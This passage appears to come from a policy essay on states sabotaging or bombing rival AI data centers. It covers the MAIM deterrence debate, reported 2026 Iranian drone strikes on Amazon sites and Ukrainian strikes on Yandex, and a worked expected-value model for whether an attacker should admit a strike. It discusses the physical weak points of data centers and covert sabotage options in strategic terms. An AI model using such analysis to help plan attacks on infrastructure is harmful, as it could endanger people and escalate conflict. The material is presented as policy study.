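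To reduce escalation risk, they suggest looking for ways to avoid large jumps in severity, set up emergency communication channels and give both sides a clear way to de-escalate. They also ask how a state could show that it would attack only data centers, not cities. Even with these measures, they rate the scenario's risk of war as high, compared with a low risk under their preferred policy, an agreement between countries to halt dangerous AI development. These ratings are their own judgments.

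### Resilience and pledges of restraint

Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government has so far approached AI the way MAIM predicts. American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of disaster, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If Mazarr is right, a government whose AI project was secretly sabotaged today would have no declared policy to help it understand why.

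Later proposals from MAIM's critics would give states less reason to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so that no single moment would justify a preventive strike. He wants countries to disperse, protect and duplicate their AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making American AI development more resilient to disruption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) instead proposes halting dangerous advances by agreement while keeping current, safe uses of AI available.

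The resilience proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting a project could look like a drastic escalation. If resilience worked, small acts of sabotage would achieve little, and a determined attacker would have to choose between giving up and attacking on a scale it could not hide.

Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programs, though he admits there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem alone. Under MAIM, a state caught sabotaging a dangerous project would be doing what it had said it would do, but under Mazarr's plan it would be breaking a public promise, which would give its rival reason to doubt any limit it offered afterward.

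## Open strikes on data centers in 2026

In 2026 Iran and Ukraine both attacked large commercial data centers with drones. Such attacks are near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, but each country was already fighting a war, and neither was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Even so, the attacks provide the best evidence so far of how governments and companies behave after someone bombs a major computing facility.

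Data centers had been targeted before 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites Microsoft's report that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones hit two directly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that came down nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region.

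AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its UAE sites. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that AWS named drone strikes as the cause the next day. Fars, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, then said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities." *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence work that uses Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

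Fars's claim about Bahrain is odd because the drone there had missed the building. Iran may have aimed at the data center and missed, or it may have come up with a reason for the damage afterward, since a government openly at war loses little by claiming a stray hit.

Later claims came directly from the Guards. On 2 April they said they had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the Amazon site and blamed "Iranian aggression," but nobody independently verified the Oracle strike at the time. The Guards reportedly said they had destroyed the Bahrain site, and in July they said they had destroyed its central infrastructure in retaliation for the American bombing of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant.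 w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found nothing on AWS's status page to confirm the July strike.

Secret saboteurs may struggle to prove what they did, and attackers that openly claim their strikes can exaggerate them. Iran's enemies could be fairly sure that it wanted to hit Amazon, but they had to check for themselves whether it had succeeded.

In September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the facilities damaged in March, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or other copies. That month, the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

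Because the United States was already bombing Iran, its response to the attacks on Amazon is difficult to separate from the rest of the war. On 11 March a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Guards and the Iranian army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* does not say who carried it out. The strike may have been retaliation in kind, or it may have been meant to stop Iranian soldiers from being paid. The same day, an outlet tied to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

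Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS article, wants Washington to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She would leave unclear which companies qualify, to preserve the government's discretion, but would answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force." These recommendations conflict somewhat. The vagueness would let a president decline to respond, which is useful in a crisis but gives an attacker a reason to doubt the threat.

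### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video that included a satellite image of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster is the first phase of a larger campus that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners including OpenAI. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, Zolfaghari said Iran would destroy energy and technology infrastructure in the region if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants.

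Iran's threat included a condition as well as a target, so it was clearer than most of the sabotage and covert aid described earlier. It also revealed that Iran knew the site's location, near an air base that hosts American troops, which had not been public. Iran could still attack the construction site after publishing its location, whereas a hacker who reveals a way into a network may lose that access.

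After the United States bombed Darkhovin in July, the Guards said they had responded by hitting an Amazon site in Bahrain rather than Stargate UAE. Iran may have decided that an unfinished nuclear plant did not meet its condition, or it may have been unable or unwilling to attack the campus. Zolfaghari had threatened a broad class of targets that included the Bahrain site, so Iran could say it had kept its word even if it chose that site because it was easier to hit.

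In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran might attack the region's data centers, AI facilities and cables if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Two Iranian security officials later said that Tehran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables, and one said it would try to prevent repairs. The analyst Alex Vatanka, quoted in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), thinks Iran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on President Trump. These were therefore threats to punish the United States through its partners, not demands that anyone stop developing AI.

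The attacks changed the UAE's plans, according to six people familiar with the project cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single 26-square-kilometer campus using 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE will now probably spread most of the project across several locations, and it is considering air defenses and underground buildings. Construction of the first phase is expected to continue, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

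Emirati officials began this review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, weeks before Zolfaghari's video, so the attacks seem to have mattered more than the threat. The project may also have commercial problems. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease.

The UAE responded to the bombing by planning to disperse its data centers, as Iraq dispersed its nuclear program after Osirak. If a raid has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, a single raid has that chance of destroying a project housed on one campus. If the project is split equally among five sites, five raids, one on each, will still destroy half of it on average, but the chance of destroying all of it falls to about 3 percent. Dispersal therefore helps most against an attacker that wants to stop a project completely.

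### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

According to War on the Rocks, hackers tied to Ukraine's security service had already attacked a Russian cloud provider's data center in April 2024, destroying 300 terabytes of data in response to Russian attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure.

In October 2026, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, Ukraine used drones to attack three of the six data centers in Russia run by Yandex, the country's largest technology company. The first attack, overnight on 7–8 October, started a fire at the data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to train AI models. Drones disabled part of a second data center, in Kaluga, on 9 October, and shut down a third, in Vladimir,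 that weekend. The following week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukraine hit an unfinished data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

Yandex, like AWS, was vague at first. An early message to its cloud customers mentioned a power outage but not a drone. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not immediately claim the attacks, but he said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). By 12 October, Kyiv was describing the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Zelensky also suggested that they had reduced bot activity on social media, a claim others soon disputed. Ukraine moved from a broad hint to an open justification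 within days, and the hint had offered it little protection because everyone knew who had sent the drones.

The strikes interrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), the historian Phillips O'Brien accuses Russia of running an information campaign to convince people that the damage was unimportant. If he is right, Russia was playing down an attack it could not hide, as Trump did after Iran fired on Al Udeid.

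The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the United States and China. The strikes will probably still set Russian AI back, since Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

| Attack | Acknowledgment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March | Fars claimed the Bahrain strike within about a week | The sites' possible support for enemy forces |
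| Amazon, Bahrain, and reportedly Oracle, Dubai, April | The Guards claimed both strikes | Killings of Iranians |
| Amazon, Bahrain, reported in July | The Guards claimed it | American bombing of Darkhovin |
| Yandex, October | A hint from Zelensky, then an open justification from Kyiv | Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers |

Only Ukraine clearly retaliated in kind. It showed what it was retaliating for by hitting the same type of target, much as Iran did in 2025 by firing 14 missiles to match the number of weapons used against it. But unlike matching the number, matching the type of target does not suggest a point at which to stop. Ukraine hit the Sberbank site only days after the third Yandex strike. CEOBS cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centers by 17 October and says more followed.

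### Sabotage outside the wars

The reported case closest to peacetime sabotage was an attempt on 18 October to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, which Russia allegedly commissioned. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses, so even this attack probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with AI.

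The 27 known attacks on data centers do not show that states prefer open force, because public reports cannot show how often states secretly sabotage AI projects. Customers notice when a data center burns, and satellites can photograph it, but outsiders may never hear about a failed training run. If saboteurs damaged 50 AI projects in a year and the public learned about one in 25, it would know of two.

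### What carries over to a peacetime crisis

Data centers would be just as physically vulnerable in peacetime. They are large and cannot move, and their cooling equipment and generators often stand outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy, who reviewed Carson's book on secret wars, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of a data center's chillers can take it "fully offline." One night of drone strikes put Amazon's sites out of action for more than six months, whereas a covert attack on a training run might set a lab back only two weeks.

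But shutting down a data center does not necessarily stop the work done there. Most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere, and an AI developer with enough chips at another site could resume from a saved copy of its model. A strike would cause a longer delay in a country that could not easily replace its chips, and in 2026 replacing them would be harder for China than for the United States.

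AWS and Yandex had to tell customers quickly that something was wrong, and millions of people noticed the outages. But a site used only for training AI might have no outside customers. If saboteurs disabled its cooling without causing a visible fire, the company and its government would have more time to decide what to say, and they might not disclose the sabotage at all.

The wartime cases are much weaker evidence of how a rival would respond to an acknowledged strike in peacetime. Iran and Ukraine were already exchanging open attacks with their enemies, so admitting to one more added little to the pressure on those enemies to retaliate. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center in peacetime, or China bombed an American one, admitting it would itself be a major escalation. Iran and Ukraine also did not demand that anyone abandon an AI project, so their attacks do not test whether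 bombing can make a government do so.

The 2026 attacks may still make a peacetime strike easier to contemplate. O'Brien expects data centers to become targets in conflicts short of war. The nuclear strategist Kahn warned that states can seldom restore a convention after breaking it, and any wartime convention against bombing commercial data centers is now much weaker. But the convention against openly bombing a major power in peacetime is stronger, and it applies whatever the target.

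American companies are also building data centers in other countries, which creates a risk of miscalculation that existed in the Gulf and would remain in peacetime. A rival might see an attack on an American-run site in Abu Dhabi as milder than one on American soil. If Washington adopted Harding's policy, it might treat the two alike, and the rival could cross an American threshold without meaning to. The host government would decide for itself whether to name the attacker, and it might want to avoid a confrontation more than Washington did.

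## Choosing between secret and acknowledged force in a crisis over AI development

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI program in peacetime, but American analysts have begun to ask when their government should. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stokes thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider measures as extreme as preventive strikes on data centers.

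Suppose American intelligence agencies tell the president that a Chinese developer is six months from a decisive AI system. The developer is training the system at one large data center and keeps copies of its work elsewhere. American hackers could ruin the training run or shut down the cooling, and bombers could destroy the building. The president must decide whether to attack and, if so, whether to admit it.

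Xi Jinping would face the same decision if an American developer were about to succeed. The attacker might also be the country that is ahead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, concludes that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

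### A rule for deciding

An admission may make the rival more likely to halt its project, but it may also bring more frequent or harsher retaliation. The attacker should therefore acknowledge the attack if:

*added chance of a halt × value of a halt > added expected loss from retaliation*

The expected loss is the chance of retaliation multiplied by its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt is worth 100 points. An acknowledged attack has a 25 percent chance of producing one and a 50 percent chance of provoking retaliation that does 60 points of damage, for an expected loss of 30. An unclaimed attack has only a 10 percent chance of producing a halt. The rival identifies the attacker 40 percent of the time and then retaliates half the time, doing 40 points of damage, so the expected loss is 8. Acknowledging the attack therefore adds 15 points of expected benefit and 22 of expected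 loss, which leaves the attacker 7 points worse off than if it had stayed silent.

Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer:

| Assumption changed | Added benefit of admission | Added loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 22 | Silence |
| A halt is worth 200 | 30 | 22 | Admission |
| The rival is certain to identify a silent attacker | 15 | 10 | Admission |
| Retaliation for an acknowledged attack costs 40 | 15 | 12 | Admission |
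| Admission also adds a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, costing 10,000 | 15 | 122 | Silence |

Acknowledging the use of force becomes the better choice once a halt is worth about 147 points. A government that thinks its survival is at stake could easily value a halt that highly.

The third case assumes that knowing who carried out an unclaimed attack does not make the rival more likely to halt. Suppose the rival halts 19 percent of the time if it identifies the attacker and 4 percent if it does not, which still averages 10 percent in the original example. If the rival is certain to identify the attacker, admission now adds only 6 points of benefit and 10 of loss, so silence remains better. The choice therefore depends on whether leaders can understand an attack that nobody has claimed, as Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue, or whether a denial weakens the message, as Pischedda and Cheon found.

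How much retaliation hurts a state depends partly on whether it is ahead in the AI race. A state that is behind may not mind if its rival attacks its AI projects in return. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. He concludes that, to deter the trailing state, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind.

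A small risk of nuclear war outweighs everything else in the table. Even if an admission made a halt certain, it would add only 90 points of benefit, less than the 100 points lost to a 1 percent chance of nuclear war.

### How an AI project differs from a reactor

China and the United States have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when other states attacked their nuclear sites. Retaliation could therefore be far worse, which favors leaving an attack unacknowledged. Mueller thinks that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but that nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold lies.

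Nuclear weapons may also make it less important to stop the project. James Fearon, who developed the audience-cost model, argues in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would probably not let a state confidently disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attack would be extremely complex, nobody could test it realistically, and the rival could add decoys or hide its weapons better. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that reached AGI second would still be hard to invade or coerce, so it has less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting there first. But some leaders might not share his view, and they would act on their own beliefs.

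The short warning time favors acknowledging an attack, because an attacker that needs a quick decision has to explain itself quickly. Stuxnet had more than two years to wear down Iran's centrifuges before anyone discovered it. In the AI scenario, if Chinese engineers took three months to recognize sabotage, half the available time would be gone before their leaders could consider giving way.

Haste can make the explanation worse, however. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A president who bypassed them could announce a strike before officials had agreed on what to demand or where to stop.

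Outsiders also have trouble observing AI progress, which favors keeping an attack secret. In 2008 American officials could justify the strike on al-Kibar with photographs taken inside the reactor, but a photograph of a data center does not show what its models can do. A president who acknowledged an attack might have to choose between exposing spies and asking the world to take the accusation on trust. A promise to stop AI development would also be hard to verify. Barnett and Scher point out that a dangerous advance might require only a little further training of an existing model, which other countries would struggle to detect.

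Finally, the project could resume elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that development might continue in hardened underground data centers or across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attack might therefore delay the project long enough to be useful, but it would be unlikely to end the project unless Chinese leaders decided to stop. This gives the attacker a reason to make sure those leaders know who attacked and what would satisfy the attacker.

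The reasons to acknowledge an attack apply mainly to China's leaders, while the reasons to keep it secret mostly concern what happens once the public knows. An attacker would therefore do best if it could tell the leaders without telling everyone else.

### Chinese and American views

Very little polling covers attacks on AI programs. The most direct test is *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. In it, 42 people from a related chat group estimated the chances of various agreements between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers unanimously recommended a military strike to stop a rapidly self-improving Chinese AI. Of that half, 38 percent, or about eight people, authorized the strike. Those who imagined the scenario also gave higher chances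 of cooperation than the others did. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI labs at 28 percent, compared with 23 percent among the others. The group is far too small and unusual to represent Americans, and the study did not cover whether the president should admit the strike.

Polls about Taiwan don't cover AI, but they give a better idea of the general mood. The Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025) found that Americans considered China the greatest external threat and had become more supportive of many preemptive and retaliatory measures against it over Taiwan. Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025) reported that 60 percent would commit US forces. But people who would defend Taiwan after an invasion might not support bombing China over AI development.

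There is even less evidence about the Chinese public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, but asked about military uses of AI. A Chinese respondent's opinion of autonomous drones is weak evidence of how that person would react if the United States bombed a Chinese data center.

American experts are divided. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says that many people criticized Stokes's recommendation as reckless. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. The game's developers say this is a growing concern.

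Players in three cyber wargames, one involving China, also disagreed about whether the US public needed to see the president respond sharply to an attack (Republic of Agora, 2025). One thought the response had to be physical and visible, because if it was covert, "Nobody's gonna know about it." A Chinese government that secretly sabotaged an American AI project could therefore face open retaliation.

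Chinese officials may not see the AI race as decisive enough to justify attacking anyone. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans develop the technology first and then copy it, in which case they would rather spy on American labs than disable them. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These views make a Chinese attack less likely, but they do not indicate how China would respond to an American one. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* reports that Chinese scholars of nuclear strategy worry about how cyber capabilities affect the nuclear balance. They might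 see a cyberattack on a data center as preparation for a more serious attack.

### Options between silence and a public claim

A government can tell some audiences and not others, or acknowledge an attack while keeping it mild:

| Option | Rival's leaders | Rival's public | Attacker's own public and other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning, then an unclaimed attack | The author, demand and limit, before the attack | An outage, or nothing | Suspicions, unless someone leaks the warning |
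| Unclaimed attack, then private admission | The author, demand and limit, after the attack | An outage, or nothing | Suspicions, unless someone leaks the message |
| Acknowledged, non-lethal cyber operation | The author and the stated reason | The same | The same |
| Open strike with a stated limit and way out | The author, the limit and the terms for ending the crisis | The same | The same |

A private warning could make the attack unnecessary, and a channel for delivering one may soon exist. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up further talks. But a warning also gives the rival time to copy its models to other sites, disconnect its networks or attack first. The rival may also not believe the warning. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington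 might assume the next one was a bluff.

The rival may also answer with a threat of its own. In their wargame, Booth and Reddie found that threats deterred players from launching cyberattacks about as well as from launching conventional attacks, although players facing a possible cyberattack made such threats less often. A rival's threat could therefore deter a government that had warned of a cyberattack from carrying it out.

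A *private admission* after the attack keeps the advantage of surprise. Israel reportedly did something similar after al-Kibar by sending its terms to Assad through Turkey. Suppose a private message is as persuasive as a public claim, with a 25 percent chance of bringing about a halt. Suppose also that the expected loss is 20 points, the same as for a silent attack when the rival is certain to identify the attacker. The net value is 5 points, compared with 2 for complete silence and −5 for a public claim. Silence is better if the message brings about a halt less than 22 percent of the time.

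China's leaders could also publish the message. The United States would then face the same public anger as if it had claimed the attack, and look as though it had hoped to escape blame. The message would need proof that the sender was responsible, which might reveal how the attack worked. A private message's main advantage is that the rival can give way without appearing to. Delaney suggests that an American government that slowed AI development after Chinese sabotage might say it was responding to its own safety worries, and Beijing could use the same explanation.

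An *acknowledged, non-lethal cyber operation* would show that the attacker was willing to take responsibility, and it would avoid deaths. In the experiments, participants demanded somewhat milder retaliation for cyberattacks and for attacks that killed nobody, though researchers have not tested this in China. The operation might do too little damage to matter, and once the attacker claimed it, defenders would look for the same method elsewhere. It could also kill people if hospitals or emergency services used the same data center. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should want AI data centers built in remote places, away from critical infrastructure.

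An open strike with a stated limit and stated terms for ending the dispute would send the clearest message and carry the greatest risk of war. American officials gave Iran a limit in June 2025 but never said exactly what would settle the dispute. A strike on a Chinese data center would need more precise terms, such as a cap on the size of training runs and regular inspections. The United States would probably also have to accept the same rules. Delaney thinks a state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself would be likely to provoke escalation, whereas one that offered to restrain its own AI development would have a better chance of a deal.

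Such a strike could fail even if the terms were fair. Chinese leaders might be unable to accept inspectors while their public was mourning people killed by American bombs. If the developers resumed work elsewhere, Washington would have to attack again and break its stated limit, or accept that the first strike had not ended the project.

Of these options, private admission fits the situation best if the president has already decided to attack. It gives Chinese leaders the information they need to stop, without making them answer to their public first. But it depends on a secret that either government could reveal, and that a large fire or widespread outage would make much harder to keep.

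### The case for using neither kind of force

The comparison so far assumes that the project is dangerous. In the earlier example of mistaken intelligence, only nine of the 28 flagged projects were dangerous, so a president who attacked one of them would have about a 32 percent chance of hitting a dangerous one.

Suppose the delay from an attack is worth 5 points on top of the value of a halt, and stopping a harmless project is worth nothing. A silent attack, which carries 8 points of expected retaliation, is better than doing nothing only if the chance that the project is dangerous is above 53 percent. A privately admitted attack requires a chance above 67 percent, and an openly acknowledged attack is no better than doing nothing even if the project is certain to be dangerous. If the chance is 32 percent, all three are worse than doing nothing, by about 3, 10 and 20 points respectively.

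An attack could also make a dangerous project more likely, as Iraq's nuclear expansion after Osirak suggests. If AGI is not yet the main goal of Chinese AI policy, an American attack might persuade Beijing to make it so. Suppose an attack raises the chance of a secret crash program from 20 to 50 percent, and the attacker would lose 30 points if such a program went ahead. That adds 9 points of expected loss, which makes even the silent attack a mistake when the president is certain the original project is dangerous.

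Limited sabotage can also lead to war if it fails. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that cannot do enough damage with cyberattacks or sabotage may see few alternatives to stronger force. It also warns that deterrence can fail because someone in the chain of command does not get the message. Refraining from an attack would not remove the risk of war, however. The paper finds that an unrestrained race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and it does not determine which danger is greater.

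RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In this model, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate by leaving each other's projects alone, but if they play only once, both choose sabotage.

Suppose each side gets 10 points if neither sabotages the other and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage is always the better choice in a single round. If the game continues, a side that sabotages the other first gains 2 points once and may lose 6 in every later round, so cooperation can last. But leaders who believe that one side is about to win the race permanently will not expect later rounds. The six-month warning that makes an attack tempting therefore also weakens this reason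 for restraint.

The president would have other options. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. This could narrow the gap without destroying anything, but China might mistake the spying for preparations for sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller would expand their resilience plan to include ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. Mueller also suggests rewards for restraint, such as shared technology. He thinks these work best as ongoing benefits that stop if the other side misbehaves, because a one-time reward gives it little reason to keep its word afterward. None of these measures would reliably stop a dangerous project within six months, so they would help most if governments began them before such a warning.
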